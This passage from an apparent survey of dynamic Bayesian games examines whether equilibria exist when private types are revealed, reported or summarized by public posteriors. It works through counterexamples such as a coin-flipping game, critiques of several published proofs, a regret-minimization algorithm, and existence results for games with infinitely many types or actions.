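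The one-stage entry game shows the difference. Entering gives the entrant an expected payoff of 0.3, the maximum of the average. Knowing the incumbent's type would raise this to 0.4, the average of the maximum. Entering is optimal in the Bayesian game, but Ko's comparison would put the entrant 0.1 below its best payoff. Ko correctly states that if nobody could gain even after seeing all the types, nobody can gain before seeing them. A note then wrongly describes this condition as necessary too.

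Even if Lemma 2 fails, Balder's theorem still gives an equilibrium for each revealed past. But choosing payoffs and actions measurably across the continuum of revealed pasts depends on the lemma, and the later steps all require such a choice. One might try to repair the lemma by choosing a whole strategy for each player at once and testing it with the correct average. The payoffs would then come from genuine Bayesian equilibria, and in the Left–Right game these payoffs do not form a convex set. Public signals could restore convexity, but the result would then concern correlated equilibria, as Nowak and Raghavan's does.

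These objections mean that the published proof does not establish the theorem for a continuum of types. They do not affect the argument for finitely many types and actions, and they do not provide an example of a game without an equilibrium.

### Computing an equilibrium

Ko also proposes an algorithm that starts with a guess at the continuation values, calculates new values from it, and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. Ko says, without proving it, that the algorithm must converge because the calculation is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed proportion.

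As printed, the formula has each player maximize over everyone's actions. This calculation is a contraction, because the guess enters only through the discounted future, but its result need not be an equilibrium. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the formula would give both players the payoff from winning every time.

If the algorithm instead looks for an equilibrium of the one-stage game at each step, it has the right target but may not be a contraction. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, but in the repeated Left–Right game, choosing Left forever and choosing Right forever are both equilibria, with values of 1 and 2. If the algorithm selects one equilibrium at each step, a small change in the guess can make that equilibrium disappear and cause the values to jump.

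The existence argument does not use the contraction, so only the guarantee of convergence depends on it. Without the contraction, an economist can still run the algorithm and check whether any type could gain by deviating from the resulting strategies.

### Reports instead of disclosure

In Ko's model, types are disclosed automatically, but players might also choose to tell each other their types. In *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* (Escobar and Toikka, 2013), players can send public messages before they act in each stage. Everyone sees the actions, the players' types follow independent Markov processes, and no player's payoff depends on another player's type, a condition called *private values*.

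Their leading example is two colluding firms. In an illustrative version, firm 1's cost is 1 or 3, firm 2's is 2 or 4, each cost persists with probability 0.9, and one buyer per stage will pay up to 10. The firms maximize their joint profit if the one with the lower cost always sells at 10. If both report truthfully, firm 2 sells only when its cost is 2 and firm 1's is 3. This happens a quarter of the time, and firm 2 earns 8 on each sale. It would therefore like to report a cost of 2 more often than its cost is 2.

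Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein had proposed giving each player a budget of reports. In this example, each firm must report each of its two possible costs in half of the stages. This works when costs are independent over time. When costs persist, firm 2 can gain by reporting 2 exactly when firm 1 reported 3 in the previous stage. Firm 2 keeps to its budget, but because firm 1's cost is probably still 3, firm 2 sells in 45 percent of stages. Its true cost is 2 in half of those stages and 4 in the other half, so its average profit is 0.225 × 8 + 0.225 × 6 = 3.15, compared with 2 if it reports truthfully.

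Escobar and Toikka prevent this with a stricter test. For each firm, they group the stages by both firms' previous reports and the other firm's current report, then compare how often the firm makes each report within a group with the true transition probabilities. After reports of 3 and 4, for example, firm 2 should report a cost of 2 about one time in ten, but under the scheme it does so every time. If a firm fails the test, random reports replace its own for the rest of a long block of stages.

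A truthful firm almost always passes and earns close to its share of the collusive profit, whatever its rival does, so each firm must earn at least about that much in any equilibrium of the reporting scheme. Escobar and Toikka use this to prove that sufficiently patient players can come close to almost any efficient division of payoffs that gives each player more than a certain punishment level. But the equilibrium reports need not all be true, and Escobar and Toikka designed the proof to avoid tracking beliefs, so the last reports may not determine the next prior as an actual disclosure would.

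For reports to reveal types after each stage, they have to be exactly truthful, as *Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games* (Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille, 2015) requires. Each player reports its current type. If types may be correlated, it also reports its previous type and action, so that a player who lied last time can start telling the truth again. Hörner and colleagues explain that each player's belief then depends only on the last stage's types, actions and public signals. The analysis reduces to a collection of one-stage Bayesian games, one for each possible set of last reports, much as in Ko's model. Players have a reason to tell the truth because their reports influence how the others will treat them later.

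Truthful reports can replace the revelation of types after each stage in two main settings, provided that the players are patient, their types keep changing and others can detect deviations in their actions. In the first, types are independent and values are private, so knowing a rival's type helps a player predict the rival's actions but does not change what the player wants. Apart from a complication with punishments, requiring truthful reports does not reduce the payoffs that patient players can achieve in this setting. In the second, the players' types are correlated closely enough that their reports can be checked against one another. In an example from Hörner and colleagues, player 1 knows how many stages remain until an event that player 2 will see, so player 2 can verify player 1's report by waiting.

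Neither condition holds in a zero-sum game from Renault. Player 1 knows whether the state is a or b. Player 1 gets 1 from player 2 if they play Top and Left in state a, or Bottom and Right in state b. Otherwise both get 0. If player 1 reported the state truthfully before acting, player 2 would choose Right in state a and Left in state b, and player 1 would get 0. Player 1 can instead secure 1/4 per stage by choosing at random and revealing nothing.

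Forced disclosure at the end of each stage gives a result in between. If the state persists with probability 0.9, player 2 chooses the column that was safe in the last state, so player 1 wins only when the state has changed and averages 0.1. Escobar and Toikka report that when the state persists with probability p between 1/2 and 2/3, player 1's exact long-run payoff without disclosure is p/(4p − 1). At p = 0.6 this is about 0.43, compared with 0.4 under forced disclosure. Player 1 would never reveal the state voluntarily, so only an outside rule can make it public.

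Punishments complicate matters because secrecy can be part of a punishment. In another example from Hörner and colleagues, player 1 prefers Top with one type and Bottom with the other, and the two types are equally likely at every stage. Player 2 wants to match player 1's choice. Player 2 can do so every time if player 1 reports its type truthfully, but can only guess if player 1 says nothing and plays its preferred action. Hörner and colleagues therefore let players withhold their types during punishments to obtain the full range of equilibrium payoffs. If types persist, the others then have to infer them from actions until truthful reporting resumes.

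## Can the public posterior stand in for the whole history?

Disclosing types after every stage keeps the relevant history short, but when types stay hidden, the public history keeps growing and a strategy has to account for all of it. The public posterior might replace this history, because it contains everything the history reveals about the players' current types, and two histories with the same posterior leave the players with the same types, payoffs and common prior. This suggests looking for equilibria in which a player's choice depends only on the stage, the public posterior and the player's own current type.

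Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium of the entry game has this form. An entrant compares the posterior with (1/2)ⁿ, regardless of the history that produced it. Ouyang and colleagues call such equilibria *common information based*, and other authors call them *structured*. Strategies of this kind are called *posterior-based* below.

### Solving a game from the end

With posterior-based strategies, a long game breaks up into one-stage Bayesian games. Ouyang and colleagues do this for games with finitely many stages, types and actions, where everyone sees the actions and the players' types are independent but may change over time:

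1. Start with the last stage. For every possible posterior b, find a Bayesian equilibrium of the one-stage game with common prior b. Record what each type expects from it, Vᵢ(b, tᵢ).
2. Go back one stage. For every b, set up a one-stage game with prior b in which player i's payoff is uᵢ(a, t) + Vᵢ(b⁺, tᵢ⁺), where b⁺ is the posterior after the actions a and tᵢ⁺ is the player's next type.
3. Find strategies and an updating rule for b⁺ that fit each other. The strategies must be an equilibrium given the rule, and the rule must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule.
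4. Record what each type now expects, and repeat the second and third steps until the first stage.
5. To play the game, start from the actual prior, look up the strategies for it, observe the actions, calculate the new posterior, and look up the strategies for that.

If every step has a solution, the result is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. After a move that no type was expected to make, the updating rule may give any posterior that excludes impossible types. The simplest choice is to ignore the move and update only for how types change on their own.

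In the third step, every type must choose well, even those to which b gives probability zero. Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* that b may not be the stage's true prior, because a player may have secretly deviated from the strategy the others used to calculate b.

### Why strategies and posteriors have to be found together

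The third step is the difficult one. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate it with two transmitters that share a radio channel for two periods. Each can store one packet of data. In every period, a new packet reaches each transmitter with probability 1/2, and a transmitter still holding a packet loses the new one, with a penalty of 2. If exactly one transmits, its packet gets through and both receive a payoff of 1. If both transmit, the packets collide and each transmitter keeps its own.

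Let q be the probability that the other transmitter sends in the last period. A transmitter with a packet has an expected payoff of 1 − 2q from sending and q − 1 from waiting, so it sends if q is below 2/3.

Suppose that at the start each transmitter is full with probability 1/2, and that one of them stays silent in the first period. If full transmitters always send, the silent one must have been empty, and it is full in the second period with probability 1/2. If full transmitters never send, silence gives no information, and the probability is 3/4. Because 2/3 lies between these probabilities, the second period would go differently in the two cases. A full transmitter's best action in the first period depends, in turn, on how the second will go.

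In this example, strategies and beliefs are consistent with each other if full transmitters always send in the first period. Silence then leads to a posterior of 1/2, and a full transmitter's expected payoff over the two periods is about −0.04 from sending, compared with −0.5 from waiting. Ouyang and colleagues solve the first period numerically for every pair of starting probabilities.

In this solution, a tiny change in first-period strategies can also make second-period payoffs jump. Suppose that in the second period transmitter 1 is full, and transmitter 2 is full with probability 1/2. If the public probability that transmitter 1 is full is below 2/3, transmitter 2 sends whenever it can, and transmitter 1's expected payoff is 0. If that probability is above 2/3, transmitter 2 stays quiet, and transmitter 1's expected payoff is 1. The usual proof that an equilibrium exists needs payoffs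 that vary continuously with strategies, so Ouyang and colleagues could not use it.

The entry game with a prior of 1/5 shows the trouble such a jump can cause. The weak incumbent has to randomize, and it will do so only if the second entrant enters with probability 1/2 when the posterior is 1/2. But the second entrant is indifferent at that posterior, so someone solving the game backwards has no reason in the last stage to pick this probability over any other. If they assume that the entrant always enters at that posterior, or always stays out, the first stage has no solution.

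To solve the last stage, one must know what the first stage will require. That is possible in this game because a posterior of 1/2 can arise in only one way, after a fight.

### Where existence is certain

This trouble does not arise when the posterior does not depend on strategies, for example when types become public after every stage. The updating rule in the third step is then known in advance. Nayyar and colleagues proved in 2013 that posterior-based equilibria exist in this case, as *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) recounts.

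For games where actions can reveal types, Ouyang and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in one class, in which a player's type never affects that player's own payoff and nobody's actions affect how types develop. These players have no direct reason to base their actions on their types. If nobody expects them to, nobody infers types from actions, so they have no indirect reason either. The proof uses an equilibrium of this kind, in which actions reveal nothing about types. One game in the class is *cheap talk*, in which an informed player sends messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. In the equilibrium from the proof, everyone ignores these messages.

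Tang and colleagues added a class of games in which players may reveal their types but don't care whether they do. In these games, a player's hidden information matters only to others whose actions don't affect that player, directly or indirectly. If two players affect each other, their types must become public.

Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that every game their model covers has a posterior-based equilibrium. One reason to expect this was that if all the other players use posterior-based strategies, a player always has a best reply that is also posterior-based, and so can ignore the rest of the history without lowering their payoff.

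### The coin that refuted the conjecture

The conjecture is false. Tang and colleagues gave a three-stage counterexample, and their 2024 paper has a two-stage version that can be described as a game with a coin.

A coin shows heads or tails with equal probability. Alice sees it and Bob does not. Alice either leaves the coin alone or turns it over, and Bob sees which she does but still cannot see the coin. Bob then guesses which side is up. If he guesses tails and the coin shows heads, he pays Alice 2. If he guesses heads and it shows tails, he pays her 1. A correct guess costs him nothing. Bob also pays Alice a bonus c if she leaves the coin alone, where c is between 0 and 1/3. Let c be 1/6.

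This game has exactly one equilibrium. Whatever the coin showed at first, Alice makes it end up heads with probability 1/3. She turns over a coin that shows tails one time in three, and leaves a coin that shows heads one time in three. Bob guesses tails with probability 1/2 if she turned the coin and 1/6 if she left it. Alice's expected payoffs are then:

| | Alice turns the coin | Alice leaves the coin |
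|---|---|---|
| **It showed heads** | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/6 + 1/6 × 2 = 1/2 |
| **It showed tails** | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 1/6 + 5/6 × 1 = 1 |

She is indifferent in both rows, so she is willing to randomize. Bob's posterior that the coin now shows heads is 1/3 whether she turned it or left it. At that posterior, his expected loss is 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 if he guesses tails and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 if he guesses heads, so he is willing to randomize as well.

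But Bob has the same posterior after both of Alice's moves and behaves differently after each. If his strategy depended only on the posterior, he would guess tails with the same probability x after both moves. If the coin showed heads, Alice would be indifferent only if 1 − x = 1/6 + 2x, which gives x = 5/18. If it showed tails, she would be indifferent only if 2x = 1/6 + 1 − x, which gives x = 7/18. No x satisfies both equations, although x = 1/3 would if there were no bonus.

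Tang and colleagues show that Alice has only one equilibrium strategy, so she cannot use different probabilities in equilibrium to make Bob's two posteriors differ. One player's gain is the other's loss, so in any equilibrium Alice must maximize the payoff she can guarantee herself. That guarantee is a piecewise linear function of her two probabilities, which means that if one corner is better than all the others, it is the only maximum. Her equilibrium strategy guarantees her 3/4, and the next best corner, always leaving the coin alone, guarantees 2/3. (The two would tie if the bonus c were 1/3, so c has to be smaller.)

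The posterior discards whether Alice turned the coin or left it, but Bob needs this fact. Knowing it wouldn't change his posterior, which is 1/3 in either case, and at 1/3 every reply is equally good for him. He needs it to choose a reply that keeps Alice indifferent. If she left the coin alone, she has already collected a bonus, and Bob has to offset it by guessing tails less often.

Remembering only the most recent moves does not help either. The posterior-based strategies in the original counterexample may also depend on the latest actions, so Tang and colleagues put an empty stage between Alice's move and Bob's. Ten empty stages have the same effect when players can use the last ten moves.

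### Almost an equilibrium

The coin game has posterior-based strategies that come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. Suppose that Alice turns over tails with probability 0.34 and leaves heads with probability 0.32. Bob's posterior is then 1/3 if she turned the coin and about 0.327 if she left it. Because these differ, a posterior-based strategy can prescribe a probability of 1/2 for the first and 1/6 for the second. Alice is still indifferent, and Bob could gain less than 0.02 by guessing differently. Alice can make this gain as small as we like by choosing probabilities closer to 1/3.

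These strategies converge to the true equilibrium, where Bob's two posteriors are equal and his strategy is no longer posterior-based. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had already encountered the non-existence problem in a related class of games, where players have fixed private types and see one another's actions. According to Tang and colleagues, Maskin and Tirole responded by defining a solution as a limit of approximate equilibria. In the coin game, that definition would allow the equilibrium that the posterior alone cannot support.

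The same sequence of strategies shows the error in a published claim that posterior-based equilibria always exist. The claim appears in Vasal (2020), *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information*, and covers games with finitely many stages in which independent private types change in response to public actions. The coin game is one of them. Alice's type is the side that is up, which her action may change, and Bob has only one type. Vasal's model has every player act in every stage, but a player with nothing to do can be given an action that has no effect. The coin game therefore meets the theorem's assumptions but has no posterior-based equilibrium, which contradicts the theorem.

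The counterexample is right, as the arithmetic above shows. Vasal's proof uses the set of strategies that treat two histories alike whenever they lead to the same posterior. The proof requires this set to be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. It shows that two other sets are closed, but then builds the set it needs from the complement of one of them, and the complement of a closed set need not be closed. In the coin game, every pair of strategies in the sequence belongs to the set because Bob's posteriors differ. At the limit the posteriors are equal but Bob's choices still differ, so the limit is outside the set.

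The set is also not convex, although the fixed-point theorem requires it to be. If Alice shifts her two probabilities slightly away from 1/3, or shifts them by the same amounts the other way, Bob's posteriors differ and he may respond with 1/2 and 1/6. Averaging the two cases makes the posteriors equal again but leaves Bob's responses at 1/2 and 1/6, so the average is outside the set.

### Which parts of the past are safe to forget?

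Players who want simpler strategies need a summary of the past that does not destroy equilibria. Tang and colleagues identify two kinds of summary that meet this condition in any game with finitely many stages, types and actions. Both are computed by a rule that is fixed in advance and does not depend on the strategies. The public posterior is usually not a summary of either kind, because the same history leads to different posteriors under different strategies.

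Summaries are *mutually sufficient* if, when the other players use only their summaries, a player's current summary and action determine the stage's expected payoff and the probabilities of the next summary, and nothing else in the player's history improves these predictions. The game then has a Bayesian equilibrium and a sequential equilibrium in which everyone uses only the summaries. If the posterior does not depend on strategies, summaries made of the posterior and each player's private information are mutually sufficient, which recovers Nayyar and colleagues' result.

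However, using such summaries can eliminate other equilibria. For example, suppose Alice first chooses 0 or 1, gaining that amount while Bob loses it. Bob then gives Alice a reward of 1 or a punishment of −1, without changing his own payoff. Bob can forget Alice's choice and still reply optimally, so an empty summary for Bob is mutually sufficient. But if Bob forgets, Alice always chooses 1 and Bob ends with −1. If he remembers, there is also an equilibrium in which he would punish her for choosing 1, so she chooses 0 and he ends with 0.

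A summary is *unilaterally sufficient* for a player if it is enough whatever the others do, even if they use their entire histories. Write hᵢ for player i's full history, kᵢ for its summary, h₋ᵢ for the others' histories and x for the current state of the game. The condition is that

P(x, hᵢ, h₋ᵢ | kᵢ) = F(hᵢ | kᵢ) × Φ(x, h₋ᵢ | kᵢ),

where F depends on player i's strategy but not on anyone else's, and Φ depends on the others' strategies but not on player i's. Given the summary, the rest of the player's history contains no further evidence about the state, about what the others have seen or about how they play.

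If every player has such a summary, using it preserves both the set of Bayesian equilibrium payoffs and the set of sequential equilibrium payoffs. The proof uses the idea that the details the summary omits can serve only as a private lottery. To the other players, someone who chooses X after some of these details and Y after others looks like someone who randomizes between X and Y. The player can therefore replace the details with an actual lottery without giving the others a reason to change what they do.

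With independent types and public actions, as in the games that Ouyang and colleagues study, the whole public history together with the player's current type is unilaterally sufficient. Players therefore lose nothing by forgetting their own earlier types, but replacing the public history with the posterior can destroy an equilibrium. That replacement caused Bob's problem in the coin game.

The guarantee for unilaterally sufficient summaries does not extend to weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which allows any beliefs after an unexpected move. In one example, Bob can first take 0.2 for himself, which lowers Alice's payoff by 1. Both players then name −1, 0 or 1, and Bob loses 1 if they name the same number. Alice gets 1 if she names either 0 or Bob's type, which is −1 or 1. Alice also has a type, −1 or 1, but it affects nobody's payoff.

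To deter Bob, Alice must name each of the three numbers with probability at least 0.2, so that he cannot avoid an expected loss as large as his gain. No single belief about Bob's type makes all three numbers equally good for her, because naming 0 always gives her a payoff of 1, and to expect as much from both −1 and 1 she would have to be certain that Bob's type is −1 and also certain that it is 1. But her two types may hold different beliefs, and if Bob's move was unexpected, each can become certain that Bob's type is the same as her own. Each type then names that number with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, which makes all three numbers equally likely from Bob's point of view.

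If Alice's strategy ignores her irrelevant type, this deterrent disappears. Sequential equilibrium already rules it out, because Alice's two types have the same evidence about Bob and must draw the same conclusion. Most theorists would therefore not mind losing the equilibrium that depends on it.

Nobody has yet found a summary that depends on strategies, as the posterior does, and still guarantees an equilibrium in general. Tang and colleagues list this as an open problem.

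### When private beliefs enter the strategies

When types are independent, a player's belief about the others doesn't depend on the player's own type, so the public posterior can stand for everyone's belief. This is no longer true if the players have private evidence about the same unknown fact. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (2025) studies games in which players see one another's actions and, in every stage, privately receive noisy signals about a fixed hidden state.

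In one example, a network is either secure or insecure, and one agent wants to use it while the other wants to attack it. Each agent receives a signal about whether the network is secure. The signal is wrong with probability 0.1 if the agent sends the network a request and 0.4 if the agent stays idle, so sending a request also gives the agent more accurate information.

Each agent's current belief that the network is secure is private, which makes it hard to use in place of the agent's long record of signals. To predict the other agent's action, an agent needs a belief about the other's belief. The other agent then needs a belief about that belief, so Harsanyi's regress of beliefs about beliefs may return.

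It stops after one step, because the agents' signals are independent once the state is given. Suppose that both states were equally likely and each agent has received one signal of the better kind. An agent's belief that the network is secure is now 0.9 or 0.1. If the network is secure, the belief is 0.9 with probability 0.9, and if it is insecure, the belief is 0.9 with probability 0.1. Everybody can calculate these conditional probabilities. An agent that holds the belief 0.9 therefore expects the other to hold it too with probability

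0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

while an agent that holds the belief 0.1 puts this at 0.18. In general, player i's belief about another player's belief ξⱼ is Σ π(ξⱼ | v) ξᵢ(v), where the sum runs over the possible states v, ξᵢ is player i's own belief, and π is public. A strategy can then depend on two things, the player's private belief and the public distribution of everyone's private beliefs in each state.

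As before, the players update both by Bayes' rule, and the strategies come from working backwards through the stages. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* derives equations that such an equilibrium must satisfy, but does not prove that they always have a solution. It cites the counterexample for independent types as a reason for caution, but presents its numerical results as encouraging.

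The equations are simpler if the hidden state and the noise are normally distributed, payoffs are quadratic and strategies are linear. Each player's private belief is then also normal, with a mean that only that player knows and a variance that everyone can calculate. But part of the public summary depends on the actions players have taken, so they cannot compute all of it before the game begins, as an engineer could for a single controller.

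### Computing an equilibrium on the full game tree

The backward procedure has to find an equilibrium for each of infinitely many posteriors. Ouyang and colleagues compare the work for each posterior to finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a two-stage game. An alternative is to keep the full history and use an algorithm that can handle large game trees.

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) adapts *counterfactual regret minimization* to two-player games. The original method plays a game against itself many times. At every *information set*, a group of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart, it records each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done. It then chooses the actions with the most regret more often. In two-player zero-sum games, the average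 strategy over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. But the method gives little weight to information sets that play rarely reaches, so behavior there can remain poor. The adapted method instead calculates regret from the player's belief at each information set, as if play had already reached it, and revises the beliefs after every round.

Giacomo Bonanno's definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium uses a single ranking of all histories by plausibility. A history stays as plausible as before when a player takes an action that the strategies use, and becomes less plausible when a player takes one that they never use. After a surprise, a player considers only the most plausible histories that fit the evidence.

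The algorithm gives these histories equal probability, which can discard the prior. In the entry game, suppose the incumbent is strong with probability 0.6 and a single entrant makes both entry decisions, so that there are two players. If the entrant comes in unexpectedly and both types fight, the entrant learns nothing about the incumbent's type, but the algorithm would move the entrant's belief from 0.6 to 0.5. The entrant would then be indifferent about entering a second time, whereas at 0.6 it would want to stay out. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions rule out this change, but Bonanno's, as Konicki and colleagues state them, permit it because they require Bayes' rule only at information sets that the strategies reach.

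Konicki and colleagues prove that, in two-player zero-sum games, the algorithm converges to an equilibrium as they define it. The coin game poses no special difficulty for the algorithm, because Bob's two situations are separate information sets and he can behave differently in each. Each round's running time grows in proportion to the number of histories and to the square of the largest number of actions.

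For other two-player games, the evidence is experimental. Konicki and colleagues tested the algorithm on about 2,000 reduced models of two versions of the card game Goofspiel with random payoffs. A program built these models from simulations, adding strategies step by step. The smaller full version has three rounds, four actions per player, and about 98,000 ways to play it through. The larger has four rounds, five actions per player, and about 47 million ways to play it through.

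The error in each solution was measured as the most a player could gain at any one information set by switching to another action. After 500 rounds of the algorithm, it averaged 0.0104 for the smaller version and 0.0113 for the larger, in games with payoffs of around 10. After 5,000 rounds, the averages were 0.0073 and 0.0096. These errors are small, but ten times as many rounds reduced them by only 30 and 15 percent, while the theoretical upper limit on the error in zero-sum games would have fallen by 68 percent. It is therefore unclear whether the remaining error would ever disappear in games that are not zero-sum. The running times were mostly longer than those of the original method, but of the same order of magnitude.

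Konicki and colleagues also used the algorithm to decide which strategies to add next when building a reduced model of a large game. In a Goofspiel variant, models built this way mostly improved faster than models built with an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In a bargaining game, the two methods showed no clear difference. The bargainers in those models often knew exactly which history they were in, so beliefs mattered little.

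## Does an equilibrium exist when stages with infinitely many types or actions are joined?

A game with finitely many stages, types and actions always has an equilibrium in which players choose optimally after every history. A game with infinitely many types or actions may have no such equilibrium, even if every stage on its own has an equilibrium after every history. Existence theorems for these games either establish only approximate equilibria or require some randomness in chance moves or in what players observe.

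### Trembles in a finite game

Every finite game with *perfect recall*, where players never forget what they knew or did, has a sequential equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson's proof uses an idea that Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, that a player's hand may tremble and select the wrong action:

1. Pick a small number ε and require every player to give each available action at least probability ε.
2. Replace each player with a separate agent for each information set, much as Harsanyi's proof has one for each type. The permitted lotteries still form a closed, bounded and convex set, so the fixed-point argument gives an equilibrium of this restricted game.
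3. Every history now has positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines all beliefs. Given those beliefs, an agent uses an inferior action only as often as the rule forces it to.
4. Let ε shrink to zero. The strategies and beliefs are finite lists of probabilities, so some sequence of them converges.
5. In the limit, no agent uses an inferior action, and the beliefs are consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense. With consistent beliefs, a player who cannot gain by changing one action cannot gain by changing several.

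The first step fails when there is a continuum of actions, because no lottery can give each of uncountably many actions positive probability. The last two steps can also fail, because strategies may converge only on average and their limit may lose the coordination between the players, as in the one-stage game where two players follow the digits of the same number.

### Solving each stage for its own prior

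Absolute continuity can fail when each later stage is solved separately. Suppose a firm sets a price between 0 and 1, everyone sees it, and players with private types then play a second stage. If the price counts as part of every player's second-stage type, the condition fails, as it does whenever players see the same number from a continuum. Kojevnikov and Song give an example where each type combines such a number with a private part.

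Conditioning on the price avoids this problem. Once everyone knows that the price is 0.4, only the players' private information is uncertain. If the public posterior over that information has a density relative to independent draws, and payoffs and action sets meet Milgrom and Weber's other conditions, the second stage has an equilibrium. The same holds for every other price. But the firm chooses a price by comparing what follows each one, so an equilibrium of the whole game also requires second-stage equilibria that give the firm a best price.

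Sometimes no choice of second-stage equilibria gives an equilibrium of the joined game. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) describes an example essentially due to Eric van Damme and Alejandro Manelli. A sender has type t, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and chooses a number a between −1 and 1. A receiver sees a and chooses b, which is 1 or −1. The sender's payoff is −|t − b + a| and the receiver's is a × b.

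The receiver's best reply is 1 if a is positive and −1 if a is negative, and either is optimal if a = 0. The sender's payoff is −|a| if b matches t and at most −1 if it does not. A sender of type 1 can therefore choose a = 0.01 and lose only 0.01, but any smaller positive a would be better. Type 1 has a best choice only if the receiver is certain to answer a = 0 with 1, and type −1 has one only if the receiver is certain to answer it with −1. These cannot both be true, so the game has no equilibrium in which the receiver responds optimally to every a.

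The second stage is easy to solve for any a, and the receiver does not need a belief about the sender's type. The problem is that even a tiny nonzero a determines which way the receiver should choose, but a = 0 does not.

### Why a fine grid can mislead

Another approach replaces the continuum with a fine grid, applies the finite theorem, and then refines the grid. Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, show that this can give the wrong answer. In their example, nature chooses θ, which is 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4. Player 1 chooses x between 0 and 1 without seeing θ. Player 2 sees only the signal s = x^θ and then guesses θ. Player 2 gets 1 for a correct guess, and player 1 gets 1 whenever player 2 guesses 1.

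On any finite grid with at least one point strictly between 0 and 1, player 1's equilibrium payoff is exactly 1/4:

- Player 1 can get at least 1/4. Let x̄ be the largest grid point below 1. The signal x̄ proves that θ is 1, because only the square root of x̄ could produce it when θ is 2, and that root is not on the grid. Player 2 therefore guesses 1 after seeing x̄, so choosing x̄ succeeds at least whenever θ is 1.
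- Player 1 cannot get more. Choosing 0 or 1 reveals nothing, so player 2 keeps the prior and guesses 2. Of the numbers in between that player 1 uses, take the smallest. Its square is smaller still, so it can arise only when θ is 2, and player 2 then guesses 2. This x succeeds at most when θ is 1.

In the continuous game, player 1 could choose the square root of x̄. The signal would be x̄ whenever θ is 2, so player 1 would get at least 3/4. The grid equilibria are therefore not close to an equilibrium of the continuous game, however fine the grid.

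Player 1's true equilibrium payoff is 0. Suppose it were some positive number v. Player 2 could not guess 1 after any signal s with probability greater than 4v/3, because player 1 could then earn more than v by choosing the square root of s, which produces s with probability 3/4. The cases where θ is 1 would therefore contribute at most 1/4 × 4v/3 = v/3 to player 1's payoff. The rest would have to come from cases where θ is 2, so player 2 would sometimes guess 1 after every signal that θ = 2 produces. But these signals arise from θ = 2 with total probability 3/4 and from θ = 1 with total probability at most 1/4, so after some of them player 2 must think 2 more likely and would never guess 1, which is a contradiction.

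### Approximate equilibrium after every history

Myerson and Reny therefore work with the infinite game itself. They start by describing sequential equilibrium without referring to beliefs. In a finite game where every chance outcome has positive probability, a strategy profile is part of a sequential equilibrium exactly when, for every ε > 0, there are strategy profiles arbitrarily close to it that give every action positive probability and in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating at any information set.

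In an infinite game, no single strategy can give every action positive probability, but a family of strategies can cover every action. For each whole number n and each finite list of actions, the family includes a strategy that follows the player's original strategy with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise picks at random from the list. As n rises and the list grows, every action eventually has positive probability and keeps it. Mathematicians call such a family a *net*, a generalization of a sequence. A *perfect conditional ε-equilibrium* is a combination of strategies with a net of nearby strategies, such that no player could gain more than ε by deviating after any set of signals that has positive probability under the nearby strategies.

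Trembles must apply to nature's moves as well as the players'. In another of Myerson and Reny's examples, player 1 chooses either −1 or a number between 0 and 1, and gets −x for choosing x, so −1 is always best. If player 1 chooses −1, player 2 sees a random number between 0 and 1 drawn by nature. Otherwise player 2 sees player 1's number. Player 2 wants to choose −1 if the number came from nature and 1 if it came from player 1.

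If only the players tremble, 0.37 has positive probability only when player 1 chooses it, because nature draws exactly 0.37 with probability zero. Player 2 would therefore have to conclude that 0.37 came from player 1, and likewise for every other number. Yet before looking, player 2 knows that the number comes from nature, so no equilibrium could pass a test that required such beliefs. Myerson and Reny avoid this problem by also perturbing nature's probabilities, which lets individual outcomes have small positive probability.

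This allows additional equilibria. Suppose nature draws θ₁ and θ₂ independently and uniformly between −1 and 3. Player 1 sees θ₁ and chooses x, which is 1 or −1. Player 2 sees only x and chooses y, also 1 or −1. Player 1 gets xy and player 2 gets θ₂y. Since θ₂ averages 1 and neither player observes it, player 2 should choose 1, and so should player 1. But the definition also permits an equilibrium where player 1 almost always chooses −1. In this equilibrium, player 2 answers x = −1 with 1 and x = 1 with −1, so player 1 gets −1 either way. The equilibrium is supported by letting nature tremble towards the single point θ₁ = θ₂ = −1 and having player 1 choose 1 only when θ₁ is −1. Player 2 then infers from x = 1 that θ₂ is −1, and so chooses −1.

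The common prior does not rule out this inference, because a density does not determine probabilities conditional on a single point. Myerson and Reny solve this by including nature's permitted trembles in the commonly known description of the game. If nature can only perturb θ₁ and θ₂ independently and to nearby values, the odd equilibrium disappears.

They use such trembles to prove that, for every positive ε, a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium exists in a large class of games with finitely many stages. In these games, a player's information at each stage is a list of particular earlier actions and chance outcomes. Action and state sets are compact, the available actions do not depend on the history, and payoffs are continuous. Chance outcomes have a continuous density relative to independent draws, and a gap separates outcomes with positive density from those with zero density. The class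 includes multi-stage Bayesian games where nature draws the types at the start from a continuous and strictly positive density, and everyone sees all the actions. The strategies may use the whole history, which can be necessary even with finitely many actions, as in the coin game.

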